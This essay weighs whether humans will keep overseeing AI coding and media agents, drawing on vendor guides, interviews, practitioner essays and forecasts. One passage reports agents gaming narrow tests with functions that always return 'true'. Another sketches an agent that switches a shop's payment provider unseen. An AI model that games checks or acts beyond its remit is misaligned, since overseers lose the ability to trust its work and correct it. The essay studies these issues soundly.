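# Will people keep overseeing AI agents that do long software and media work?

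## What people do when they hand work to an agent

An AI agent is a system that uses tools, such as running code or editing files, to carry out a task in many steps. It is usually built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A chatbot returns text and leaves the work to the person who asked, while an agent with access to a folder of code can read the files, change them, run the program and try again when it crashes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) uses a similar definition, which includes software that plans and acts by itself towards a user's goal and excludes tools that only complete the code a programmer is typing. Film and design companies sell agents too. *AI creative agents* (Retta, 2026), a guide from the video company Runway, describes a system that takes a brief, plans the steps,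 generates a first version, checks it and returns something close to a finished piece.

Delegation means giving an agent a whole task with a goal, instead of directing each step. This gives the agent much of the discretion over the work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a person makes a request such as "fix this code", the agent decides what the request means, which actions to take and what to report afterwards, but the person still bears the consequences. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), delegation takes more than splitting a job into parts, and also involves assigning authority and responsibility, judging risk and monitoring performance.

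Oversight means specifying, approving, steering, reviewing and accepting delegated work. People who use agents for software and media work do a good deal of this today. Whether they will continue as agents get better and cheaper is disputed, and the dispute is hard to follow without a clear picture of the work.

Two tasks can illustrate this. An online shop wants to move its payment code from one provider to another. A water bottle company wants a 90-second film about its new model and has written a brief.

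### How a long run proceeds

The user gives the agent a goal and, often, limits on what it may access or change. The agent then works in a cycle. *How Claude Code works*, the AI company Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, divides this cycle into gathering context, acting and verifying. When a user asks it to fix failing tests, Claude Code runs the tests, reads the errors, finds and reads the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. It uses the result of each step to decide what to do next. A cautious user can ask for a plan first, and the agent will explore the code and propose an approach without editing the source files.

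In the simplest arrangement, the agent decides when it has finished. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a stricter arrangement in which the user sets a finishing condition, such as a page-speed score of 90 with a limit of five tries. Whenever the agent is about to stop, a second model checks the condition and restarts the work if the score is too low.

Such runs can last more than a day. In *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, Choi gave OpenAI's coding agent an empty project and asked it to build a design tool. It ran for about 25 hours without interruption and produced about 30,000 lines of code, testing and repairing as it went. This was an experiment on a model that OpenAI has since replaced, so 25 hours is an example of a long run, not an upper limit. A model can work with only so much text at once, which causes a problem in long runs. When the space fills up, Claude Code condenses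 the earlier conversation into a summary, which may drop detailed instructions from the start. For example, a rule about refunds that the shop's engineer typed in the first hour may be gone by the tenth. Anthropic therefore tells users to keep lasting rules in a separate file.

For the payment task, the agent would read the old code, replace the calls to the old provider, move stored records and make a test purchase in a browser. Liang and Ho built 11 test environments around this kind of work for the payments company Stripe (*Can AI agents build real Stripe integrations?*). The best runs averaged 63 turns, and Claude Opus 4.5, now an old model, averaged 92% on four tasks that covered both the server and the customer's side. Stripe has since made a stronger claim in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*, where Banna calls agents "fully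 capable of independently writing code" and connecting it to services like Stripe's.

The film is made from different materials but in a similar order. In invideo's *AI Commercials*, a vendor's account of its own product, the agent reads the brief, the brand rules and pictures of the item being advertised, and returns a plan. It then settles how the item will look, proposes a cast and a visual style as still frames, draws storyboards (sketches of each planned shot) and generates the shots one by one. Music, logo, price and legal line come last. Adobe (2026) offers several of the same steps, including storyboards, video generated from them and a first cut of existing footage.

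### Five points at which a person may act

Somebody has to say what the result should be before anything runs. This is harder than it sounds for payment code, because a program can run without errors and still handle money in ways nobody chose. In Stripe's *Reading the signals*, David Benchi, who reviews integrations for large customers, describes code that created the order only after the bank had authorised the payment. If the customer closed the browser tab in between, the shop held the money with no matching order, and no alarm went off. Benchi therefore spends the first fifteen minutes of a review on the business rather than the code, discussing what should happen to the money and what must never happen to it.

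The bottle film also has fixed requirements, such as its length and the price on screen, but much of its goal is a matter of taste. Tomašev and colleagues use logo design to show that when success depends on preference, a person typically has to supply the values and give feedback over several rounds. The marketing manager may realize that the film should feel calmer only after seeing the boards. People therefore continue to specify a film while it is being made, and to some extent this happens with software too. The 17 experienced developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed wrote standing instructions, drafted plans with the agent and sometimes wrote the crucial lines themselves to show what they meant.

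A person may also approve single actions. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks before it edits a file or runs a command. In its automatic mode, now the default for interactive terminal sessions, a classifier (a model that sorts actions by risk) reviews most actions and blocks the dangerous ones without asking the user. Approval matters most when nobody can undo the action. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before changing it, so a bad edit is easy to undo, but Anthropic warns that it has no such copy for actions on remote databases or live services. The shop's engineer can safely let the agent rewrite code all afternoon but may still want it to ask before it touches customer records or switches the live checkout. invideo's users can similarly have the agent ask before every action, ask only before it generates footage, or carry on while they review. A bad shot harms nobody until the film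 is released, so approvals during production mostly save money on footage the client would reject.

An intervention is a correction, answer or redirection that a person gives while the agent is working. Liang and Ho saw some agents test their upgraded payment code with a customer number that did not exist and take the resulting error message as proof that the code worked. An engineer watching them could have told them to create a test customer first. The film's producer might stop a run when the bottle cap changes colour in the third shot, before ten more shots repeat the mistake. Two common measures of agents' ability show how far they get without such help. The unassisted success rate is the share of tasks that agents complete correctly without intervention. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an agent completes with a stated probability,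 usually 50% or 80%.

The developers in Dhanorkar's interviews seldom watched an agent while it worked. They had split the work into small pieces, which the researchers think made watching less necessary. Some had found that an agent did not recover when redirected, so they stopped it, rewrote the request and started again. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. The interviews show how early, heavy users worked with agents on tasks much shorter than Choi's.

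A person may then review and accept the result. For the shop, this means reading the changed code, running the tests, buying something in test mode and seeing what happens when a card is declined. Liang and Ho count a mostly correct payment integration as a failure. How closely people look depends on the stakes. One developer in Dhanorkar's study read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations. The film takes 90 seconds to watch, but the reviewer must also compare the product with the real one, check the price and the legal line, and decide whether the film is any good. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users and found that the failures users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. Review capacity, the amount of agent output that the available people can check properly in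 a given time, limits how much of this checking anyone can do.

Finally, somebody is responsible for the work. If the new code charges customers twice, they will complain to the shop, and if the film shows the wrong price, the bottle maker will have to deal with it. Some projects put this responsibility in writing. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line with which contributors certify their code, and requires a human submitter to review the code, sign it and take full responsibility. But a shop owner is responsible to customers even for code the owner has never opened, so being responsible for the work does not show that anyone is overseeing it.

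### In, on and out of the loop

People often call all this "human in the loop", but the phrase is too broad. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* found at least three meanings in use: people prompt the system, take over at key moments, or check the final work.

In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, Morris (2026) distinguishes two loops. In the "why loop", people turn an idea into working software, see what it does for them and revise the idea. In the "how loop", people or agents produce the code, tests and infrastructure that the software needs. Morris, a technologist at the consultancy Thoughtworks, expects people to keep running the why loop because they are the ones who want its results. Their role in the how loop is an open question.

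A person is in the loop when the work cannot proceed or ship until that person acts, and on the loop when the agent proceeds by itself while the person watches, sets the rules and can step in. Morris distinguishes the two by what the person does after a disappointing result. Someone in the loop fixes the result or tells the agent to fix it, while someone on the loop changes the harness (the specifications, checks and instructions around the agent) so that the fault does not come back. Morris's colleague Birgitta Böckeler, in *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), divides a harness into guides, which steer the agent before it acts, and sensors, which check what it has done. If the shop's new code keeps retrying expired cards, an engineer in the loop corrects the retry code, while an engineer on the loop adds an automatic check that rejects any build with that behaviour. In the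 film, someone in the loop repairs one shot with a wrong label, while someone on the loop corrects the reference picture behind every shot.

People are out of the loop when nobody watches the work or checks the result before somebody uses it. Morris's milder phrase, "outside the loop", describes people who leave the how loop to agents but still try the software and ask for another version. Morris also sees a path to removing people more completely, in which agents propose improvements to their own harness and the safer proposals take effect automatically. Morris suspects this may end up looking much like humans out of the loop for standard, frequent types of work.

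*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles for the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, and argues that developers choose the role regardless of how capable the agent is. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run alone on a simple job.

### What could last, and in what form

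Predictions about oversight tend to combine three separate questions: whether oversight will continue, whether people will do it, and whether it will be anyone's main job.

Checking could easily continue after people stop doing it themselves. Something must check that the payment code obeys the shop's rules, and Stripe recommends a separate verifier agent that applies those rules to every build. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the "user" of an agent may be another AI system. Anthropic lists what people can hand over as they gain confidence: first the check, then the decision to stop, then the trigger that starts the work, and finally the prompt. Benchi maintains that a person still decides what "correct" means in such a system, which would leave people a much smaller role than reading code.

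A human role also doesn't have to be a job. The shop's owner might spend one afternoon on a payment migration and not think about it again for years. For some engineers, though, oversight is becoming the job. A passage in *Fragments* (2026), on the software writer Martin Fowler's site, says that senior engineers who fear their job is turning into approving diffs (lists of changed lines) are right, and advises them to work on the harness instead. Many more people could oversee agents occasionally while fewer make a living at it.

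Whether people keep overseeing agents will depend partly on prices and products. Unit cost is the cost of one completed task, including failed attempts. If each attempt costs $20 and half of them fail, a completed task costs $40 on average. Delegation infrastructure is the software around a model that makes it practical to hand work to it, such as permissions and review screens. Companies can sell this software separately or make it a standard feature of a larger product, which is called absorption.

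People may keep a lasting, substantive role, in which they understand enough to object and have the power to make their objections count. The shop's engineer decides the rules for the money, reads the parts of the code that move it, and sometimes refuses to go live. The bottle maker's creative director rejects a technically clean cut because it makes the product look cheap. Neither has to inspect everything. Thoughtworks' *Cybernetics and the “human-on-the-loop” in agentic coding* compares the role to that of a manager, who runs a system without checking each employee's every move, and suggests picking three complex changes at random each week and reading them closely.

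People could also keep approving the work without really checking it. The engineer might see that the tests have passed and approve several thousand changed lines without opening them, or the director might sign off the film from a row of thumbnails. The procedure would look the same from outside because a person would still be approving the work. Thoughtworks calls this "rubber-stamping" and expects it where people insist on checking every change but cannot keep up.

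People could also have no role at all. An agent that runs the shop's back office could find a cheaper payment provider, rewrite the code, test it and switch the checkout over, and the owner would learn of the change from the monthly accounts. An advertising system could make forty versions of the bottle film, publish them and keep those that sell, without anyone at the company watching any of them. The shop and the bottle maker might still be held responsible for what these systems released.

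## The case that people will keep overseeing agents

Many people who work with agents every day expect the human role to last, but they disagree about what it will be. Some think a person will always have to set the goal, and others think a person will have to look at the result. Even if people always have to set the goal, they may not have to look at the result.

Addy Osmani, a software engineer, makes one version of this case in a series of essays. In *Agentic Code Review* (2026), he writes that the days of a person reading every line are over, but that "the human moves up a level". In *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates* (2026), he writes that someone still chooses the problem and the architecture, sets the standard of quality, and decides which checks to trust and when the evidence is good enough to ship.

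Osmani asked people to read less code as 2026 went on. Early in the year, Osmani called human oversight of security "absolutely non-negotiable" and wanted a person to review any code that touched payments, logins or secrets. In June, Osmani had agents sort incoming changes by risk but still decided personally what to accept. In August, Osmani (2026) wrote in *Agentic Code Quality* that people at the end of the process should step in only when the automated checks break down. By October, Osmani was writing with two colleagues from Anthropic's Claude Code team, and Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, aim for most changes to go in with at most one person in the loop, who can be the author of the change. These essays cover different kinds of projects, so Osmani's opinion may have changed less than it appears. Throughout, Osmani has held that people decide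 what to build and are responsible for what ships.

Tom Johnson, who writes documentation for programmers, says in *Why long-running tasks autonomously carried out by agentic AI aren't the future* (Johnson, 2025) that long unattended runs don't suit 90% of the documentation tasks Johnson does, and that most of these need the writer and AI to work out the answer together in conversation. Johnson admits to being "likely biased", since the conclusion protects Johnson's own profession. The essay is also a year old, and most of the agents Johnson was using at the time finished in under ten minutes.

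In *Position*, Wang, Yang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and other universities argue that research on coding agents concentrates on what agents can do alone and neglects the people who use them. They ask researchers to measure whether an agent understands the task, responds to correction, produces work that people can check, and learns from one session to the next. They also address the objection that all this is a "fleeting need" because AI will soon do the coding. Even then, they reply, people would stay involved, but their effort would move to specification and evaluation.

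### Goals that are incomplete when the work starts

People who hand over a task leave out some of what would make the result a success. They could have written down part of it at the start, but the rest depends on preferences they will form only when they see a draft, or on facts that will change. Only the person whose goal it is, or someone who can speak for them, can fill these gaps, so one of them must stay involved until the work is done.

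Johnson illustrates this with a documentation page that needed adapting for a new API (an interface that lets one program use another). The AI drafted the page and kept two tables of permitted values from the old version. Johnson asked how the tables differed, had the AI add an example, and agreed to move the section nearer the top. Then the engineers reported that this difference did not exist in the new API and asked for a single list. Johnson compares this work to a chef tasting soup and deciding what it lacks. Johnson also tried ending conversations by asking the AI for one prompt that would handle a similar task in future, and concluded from the results that most of these conversations could not be turned into a script.

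In *What AI Agents Reveal About Technical Documentation*, Scott Abel (2026) reports a similar experience from several days of building an application with Claude. Abel had described the same workflow in two different ways and noticed some of the business rules only when Claude could not continue without them.

Wang and colleagues call one common failure the "clarification spiral". An agent starts work on a wrong assumption, the user rejects the result and adds a requirement, and a new misunderstanding appears. They propose to measure how well an agent has understood a task as

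G = sim(z_H, z_C)

where z_H is the task the user has in mind, z_C is the task the agent has inferred, and sim is a measure of how similar the two are. This works for information that the user had and failed to pass on. It works less well for Johnson's page, where z_H itself changed halfway through. An agent with a perfect score at the start would have written a page with two tables, which was wrong by the end. Wang and colleagues recognise that real users change their minds during a task, and want simulated users to do the same.

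One objection is that agents can ask questions and show prototypes. In Johnson's example, the AI pointed out the confusing tables in its first reply, suggested the better order and asked what to do about conflicting names. An agent could interview the user for ten minutes, show three rough versions and settle most of the open points before a long run. Osmani describes an engineer, Kun Chen, who works roughly like this. Chen writes detailed plans, leaves 20 to 30 agents to work on them for hours, and ships around 40 changes a day with hardly any code review. Johnson's engineers could also have told the agent about the single list directly, since the task needed someone who knew the API but not necessarily the writer.

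The reply is that somebody still has to answer the questions and look at the prototypes. Wang and colleagues point out that many decisions are personal, specific to one organisation, or dependent on something only one person knows. A more skilful agent would not know these things either. This seems right, but it may leave people only a small role. An agent that remembers earlier answers will ask fewer questions, and a user may need only a few minutes to choose between prototypes. Some goals are also fully specified from the start. When Johnson had agents fix the grammar, style and links on a documentation site, they corrected more than 70 small faults in an hour or two.

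Incomplete goals are therefore a good reason to expect people to keep specifying work and deciding whether they want the result, but not to expect them to search it for mistakes. Conor Bronsdon (2026) writes in *My Robot Army*, "I don't read code anymore," but still defines each task and its limits, and decides the exceptions that an AI overseer brings up. Kent Beck, in *Party of one for code review*, gives a reason to look at the result even when working alone, which is to check "does this change do what I intended?" The owner of the online shop can partly answer that by trying the new checkout, but this would probably not reveal that an order disappears when a customer closes the browser tab at the wrong moment.

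### Confidence takes as long as before

A second argument for lasting oversight is that agents write code faster than people can review it. Armin Ronacher (2026), in *The Final Bottleneck*, notes that writing code used to take longer than reviewing it. Osmani adds that a senior engineer could read faster than a junior could write, so review kept up without anyone planning for it. Agents now produce a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph. Osmani says the one step that has not become faster is "a person being confident the change is right". If nobody should ship work until a person has that confidence, review capacity limits how much gets shipped, and human judgment becomes more valuable as code gets easier to produce.

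Osmani supports this with figures from companies that measure software teams. GitClear found that daily AI users produce about four times as much code as non-users, but that their productivity was only about 12% higher than their own a year earlier. Osmani reads this as four times the code for a tenth more value, and attributes the gap to review work. But only the second figure compares the same people over time, so much of the gap may have nothing to do with review. Faros AI found that as teams used more AI, the median time spent on a review rose by 441.5%, and changes merged (added to the shared code) without review rose by 31.3%. Osmani warns that Faros sells products in this market. The rise in unreviewed changes also counts against the argument, since teams without enough capacity to review changes often merged them anyway.

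Osmani did much the same on a personal project. A new "favourites" feature passed its tests and seemed to work in the browser, so Osmani merged it. A couple of days later, Osmani wanted to adjust the feature but couldn't explain how it worked.

Osmani helped to write the best objection to this argument. Osmani, Lunt and Wang argue that what matters is what could go wrong with a change and which check would catch it, and that "did a human read the code?" is an "imprecise proxy" for this. Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code. It tests its own changes, and a second agent reviews them without having seen the first one's work. Further agents look for bugs, others vote on each finding, and a separate security review can block the change. A classifier then decides whether none, one or two people must approve it. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while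 the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. As recently as March, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* described approving a change as "a human call". According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the team now says that nobody keeps a complete picture of the codebase in mind.

Meta has a similar system for changes of low and medium risk. DX's *What are code reviews even for* reports that the system has let through more than 331,000 changes, and that engineers had to undo these about a third as often as other changes. Safer changes would need undoing less often whoever reviewed them, so this comparison makes the system look better than it is. Even so, both companies ship a great deal of code without waiting for a person to become confident in each change.

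Osmani's June essay replies that if one agent writes the code, another reviews it and a third judges it, they may all be wrong in the same way, especially if they come from the same family of models. Osmani calls the result "borrowed confidence", because people adopt the system's certainty although nobody has understood the work. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that when the same AI writes both the code and its tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence, and the user has to check them too.

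In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a developer who writes as paddo (2026) looked for such shared mistakes. In 51 cases, a model from another company reviewed a change after Claude had, and in 29 of them it found a serious bug. In one, the code counted a refund twice after a timeout at Stripe. paddo calls the numbers rough, and 12 of the 29 cases come from one large change. The results still suggest that Claude misses bugs when it reviews its own work. But the remedy was to use a different model, and paddo has no human reviewer in most projects.

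A different model helps less when nobody has written the requirement down. Osmani describes an agent asked to add GitHub to a page of sign-in options. The page has room for only three, so the agent removes one that customers were using. Automated checks can pass because nobody specified that the old option mattered. This is a good reply, but it comes from the argument about incomplete goals and has little to do with how fast people gain confidence.

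The speed argument therefore supports people on the loop, who choose the checks, inspect samples and read the riskiest changes. The Claude Code team partly works this way, and paddo notes that a person must still approve changes to billing, the automatic updater and the files that control automated testing. How long this lasts depends on how good machine checking becomes. If human approval caught nothing extra even in billing code, the argument would give no reason to keep it.

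People may also keep reviewing code because it helps teammates stay in agreement. The programmer ezyang (2025), in *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs*, argues that this should be its main purpose within teams. Ronacher, in a passage quoted by Simon Willison, says that having to read a colleague's code and ask questions "synchronizes people". Agents that are better at finding bugs would not replace this. But it matters only where several people share responsibility for the software, and they might use meetings or design documents instead.

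### Someone to stand behind the work

Clients and the public want someone to answer for work that goes wrong. Ronacher expects people to find ways of taking responsibility for what they ship "because society will demand it", and argues that machines without feelings can never be responsible. Osmani makes the more practical point that nobody can page a model at three in the morning. People who must answer for work have a strong reason to check it first, so checking should last as long as clients and the public want someone to be responsible.

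Matteo Collina, who works on the widely used programming tools Fastify and Undici, argues in Adventures in Nodeland that people will keep overseeing agents. Collina calls the human in the loop "the point" rather than a temporary limitation. If a security hole appears in Undici, Collina is responsible for it and cannot pass that responsibility to an AI.

But a company can take responsibility for an agent's work without anyone checking it. The shop owner who never opens the payment code could refund every customer charged twice and treat the refunds as a cost of business. A company could also name a responsible person who checks very little. Kyle Kingsbury, quoted by Willison (2026), predicts that some people will find work as "meat shields", who are accountable for the AI systems they supervise. He adds that companies may find it convenient to have subcontractors to blame when the whole system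 misbehaves.

Defenders of human oversight can answer that this kind of responsibility is worth little to the customer. The investor Tomasz Tunguz describes what the writer Dan Davies calls an "accountability sink", using the example of an airline passenger who wants to change a delayed flight. The clerk and two levels of managers would all like to help, but they say the computer won't allow it. A shop that refunds its customers but has nobody who can find the fault will keep charging people twice. This is a good reason to want a person who understands the system and has the power to change it. But that person might do nothing until something breaks, and plenty of companies stay in business with customer service like the airline's.

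The demand for responsibility is therefore a reason to have a named person who can put things right. Whether that person also checks work before release depends on how much a failure would hurt them, which law and contracts partly determine. Collina's reputation depends on a few well-known projects, so careful checking makes sense. A company that can spread the cost of mistakes over thousands of customers may decide that paying for mistakes is cheaper than checking for them.

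## The case that human oversight is a passing stage

Those who expect human oversight to fade argue that a person doesn't have to be the one who decides whether an agent's work is good enough to continue. People came to think of this as human work because, until recently, only a person could do it. On this view, once a test, a written rule or a second model can make a particular judgment as reliably as a person, the person can leave that step without making the results worse. People will therefore hand over judgments in order of difficulty, starting with the easiest.

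The essay *AI Agents Should Own What We Used to Own* makes a mild version of this case, in which people would still set the goal and accept the result. It argues that agents should take over the checking in between because people can review only so much work. Its example is a change to a website. In the older way of working, the agent edits the code, a person opens the page and reports that the layout is broken, and this repeats until the page looks right. An agent that can inspect the page in a browser can find the broken layout itself, so the person sees only the finished feature.

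The software company madewithlove goes further and expects that "the loop will be completely automated." It says coding no longer needs people, calls approving colleagues' changes a waste of time, and expected quality assurance to be automated within the year. People would look at the running product once or twice a day and ask for changes.

### The order in which people let go

Approving individual actions is the first kind of oversight that people have given up. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a classifier already decides whether most commands may run. The question is narrow, most commands are harmless, and a person who has to answer every few minutes can't do anything else. The strongest objection is that a classifier may recognise a command that deletes records without detecting that they are the only copy. An engineer could write a rule to protect those records, or give the agent no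 access to them, but only after thinking of the danger. This leaves people to approve a short list of actions that nobody can undo.

Line-by-line review is the next form of oversight to go. According to Osmani, Lunt and Wang, the Claude Code team aims for the least human review time that doesn't raise the rate of incidents or reverted changes. The team counts human approvals and comments and measures how long each change waits for a person. If failures don't rise when these numbers fall, the team can cut further, and the method includes no point at which to stop. Agents are also producing far more than people can read. In Anthropic's main code repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, daily changes rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September.

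According to paddo, the team also turns every past incident into a test for its reviewing agents and rejects any change to those agents that doesn't raise their score. People who have caught a mistake once shouldn't have to catch it again. madewithlove answers the argument that review keeps teammates informed by saying that when nobody writes code by hand, colleagues no longer need to know what each other's agents wrote.

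But tests made from past incidents cover only the kinds of failure that have already happened. Anthropic is also more cautious with its customers than with itself. Its commercial Code Review service reports findings but does not approve or block changes, and Anthropic tells teams in its training course to require approval from a person responsible for the code. The Claude Code team tries new versions on Anthropic's own staff first and can withdraw them quickly, so it has more room for error than a shop with one engineer and a live checkout.

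Acceptance testing, the check that finished software does what its users need, is harder to automate. StrongDM, which sells software that controls access to companies' systems, has tried to automate it. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, its chief technology officer, McCarthy (2026), sets two rules: people must not write code, and they must not review it. McCarthy says this became possible in late 2024, when a new version of Claude began to improve a program over many rounds of work, whereas earlier models had accumulated errors until the program collapsed.

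At first the agents cheated. Given a narrow test, an agent would write a function that always returned "true", which passed the test and did nothing useful. The team therefore replaced tests with "scenarios", each of which follows a user through a whole task, and often stored them outside the code, where the agent couldn't rewrite them to suit itself. A model judges the results, and the team calculates

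satisfaction = runs that probably satisfy the user ÷ all observed runs

StrongDM also built working imitations of services such as Slack and Google Drive, so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour without disturbing the real services. The online shop could likewise imitate its payment provider. It could then simulate customers who close the browser tab just after the bank authorises a payment, and reject any version of its software that loses the order.

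Someone still has to think of the closed-tab case, though that could be an agent. The larger weakness is that a model determines what counts as satisfied. If the model lacks the information that customers hate a certain message, a score of 99% won't reveal the problem. McCarthy also gives no figures for faults that reached customers. Willison had seen a demonstration and linked it to the "Dark Factory" level of AI adoption, where nobody looks at the code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) finds it striking that a team building security software sees human review as an obstacle.

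This approach works best when people can say exactly what they want. Mechanical Orchard's *The Software Dark Factory*, a vendor's case for replacing old systems without a human in the loop, requires that customers know what they want and how to prove they got it. Replacing an old system is a favourable case because the new program's output can be checked against the old one's. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends differential tests, which compare the output of two programs given the same input, and property tests, which check that a rule holds across many inputs. The shop could run last month's orders through both versions of its payment code and compare the results, and it could also check that no refund exceeds the original charge. Neither test would help much with a product that nobody has built before.

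The last step is choosing what to build, and most of the companies that have removed people from the other steps still keep them in this one. StrongDM has people define what the system should do and which constraints matter, and madewithlove leaves taste and architecture to them. There are small signs that this is changing. O'Reilly describes an Anthropic employee who had not yet fixed a reported problem when a colleague's agent noticed it and fixed it. The employee found out only when their own agent saw that the work was done.

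That agent was dealing with a problem somebody had already reported. Whether the shop should start selling subscriptions depends on what its owner wants from the business, which a better model of the market can't determine. An owner who only wants more profit could hand over this decision too, but one who also cares what kind of shop it is would have to stay involved. The bottle maker could likewise hand over its decisions about films if it judged them only by sales.

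### Forecasts for automated coding and research

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects the technical obstacles to disappear soon. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by a substantial amount. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had put the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

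Their main reason was a report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues then projected the trend forward using several methods. Most gave dates in 2027, but one, based on developers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up, gave mid-2028. These methods are less independent than they look, because several rely on evidence about one company.

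For coding alone, the group forecasts an "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a simple calculation based on u, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It assumes that u − 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that u was 2, that u − 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder requires a u of 20. On those estimates, u − 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Doubling every three and a half months would give November 2027. Halstead was less confident and gave a 60% chance by January 2030.

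The dates depend heavily on assumptions like these. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) noted in February that changing one setting in the group's earlier model could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The August calculation was partly a response to this weakness. One of the forecasters has called a disagreement with Kokotajlo about coding dates a ["pure vibes-level difference"]. The forecasters' record is mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was running at 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to 75%. In November the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario, and their August model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the group has moved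 in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Even if the forecasts are right, they don't show that human oversight will be useless. AI reaches the superhuman researcher stage when a company would choose AI researchers with no people over the best people with no AI. That company could still get better results by having a few people check the AI researchers. Lifland and colleagues themselves want a pause, because they think companies are not on track to make such a system share human aims. A very capable agent with the wrong goals needs more checking, although people may find it harder to check.

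### How long people helped chess programs

In chess, people remained useful for years after programs could beat them. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2005, an online tournament allowed any combination of people and programs, and two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also used programs. The amateurs were good at getting their programs to analyze the right positions deeply. Kasparov wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that teams of people and machines had outplayed even the strongest machines.

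This advantage seems to have disappeared between 2014 and 2017. Kevin Kelly reported in *Wired* that mixed teams won 53 games at a 2014 event and programs alone won 42, although these totals mean little without the number of games each side played. A program playing alone reportedly won a similar event in 2017. These dates are rough because they come from a few online tournaments in which some players had much faster computers than others. Correspondence chess players may use programs and take days over a move. Nearly all games in their recent world championship finals have been draws, which suggests that whatever a person still adds rarely changes the result.

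In chess, people and programs remained useful partners for something like two decades after a program beat the world champion. After that, a person who overruled the program was usually making a mistake. Agents are improving faster than chess programs did, so the same stage could be much shorter in software. But the goal in chess is the same for everyone, while the goal in software often depends on what people want. The chess precedent is therefore strong for tasks with an agreed goal, such as making a page load faster, and weak for deciding what the page should offer.

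### Why people stopped reading machine code

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into the instructions that a processor runs. In the 1950s many programmers doubted that a compiler could match instructions written by hand. Compilers improved, and today most programmers never look at the output, though specialists still read it when they need extra speed or suspect a security fault. Supporters of full automation expect a similar change with agents, in which people would write the brief and only specialists would read the code that the agent produces.

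The comparison is weaker than it looks because a compiler works to a fixed specification. The rules of a programming language determine what nearly every valid program must do, so a compiler can be wrong regardless of anyone's preferences. Yang, Chen and colleagues relied on this fact in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They ran random programs through several compilers and looked for differing results. They found more than 325 previously unknown bugs without needing a programmer to explain what the programs were meant to do.

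If a shop asks two agents to "move our checkout to the new provider", one might write a program that keeps retrying a declined card, and the other might write one that cancels the order. Comparing the programs would reveal the difference, but the brief doesn't settle which is right. *Why both sides are wrong about human-in-the-loop* argues that every specification has such gaps and that the agent fills them with its best guess, "silently, confidently". The shop may learn about the guess only when customers complain.

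People could write more complete briefs, as StrongDM tries to do with its scenarios. But a brief that settled every case would be nearly as long and exact as a program, and writing it would be much of the work the shop wanted to hand over. The compiler precedent therefore gives good reason to expect that people will stop reading most code, but much less reason to expect that they will stop answering questions about what the code should do.

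### Approval without understanding

Human approval might also survive after it has stopped doing anything. No company has to decide on this. As the automatic checks improve, fewer faults reach the person at the end, and as agents write more of the code, that person understands less of it. The value of a human check on one change is roughly

V = p × c × L

where p is the chance that the change still has a serious fault after the automatic checks, c is the chance that the person catches it, and L is the loss it would cause. Suppose that one change in 50 has such a fault, the shop's engineer catches half of them, and each would cost $10,000. Checking a change is then worth $100. If better tools reduce the faults to one in 1,000, and an engineer who no longer knows the code catches one in ten, it is worth $1, or about a minute of the time of an engineer paid $60 an hour. The engineer will spend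 about a minute on it. The company may still keep the approval step because its customers or its insurer expect one.

This is already partly visible on the Claude Code team, where nobody has a complete picture of the code, according to InfoQ. Agents have also taken over some of the discussion that used to keep people informed. According to paddo, agents on that team once reviewed one change more than 50 times overnight. The reviewing agent now stops after three rounds and asks the author to reconsider, which at least brings a person back when the agents are stuck.

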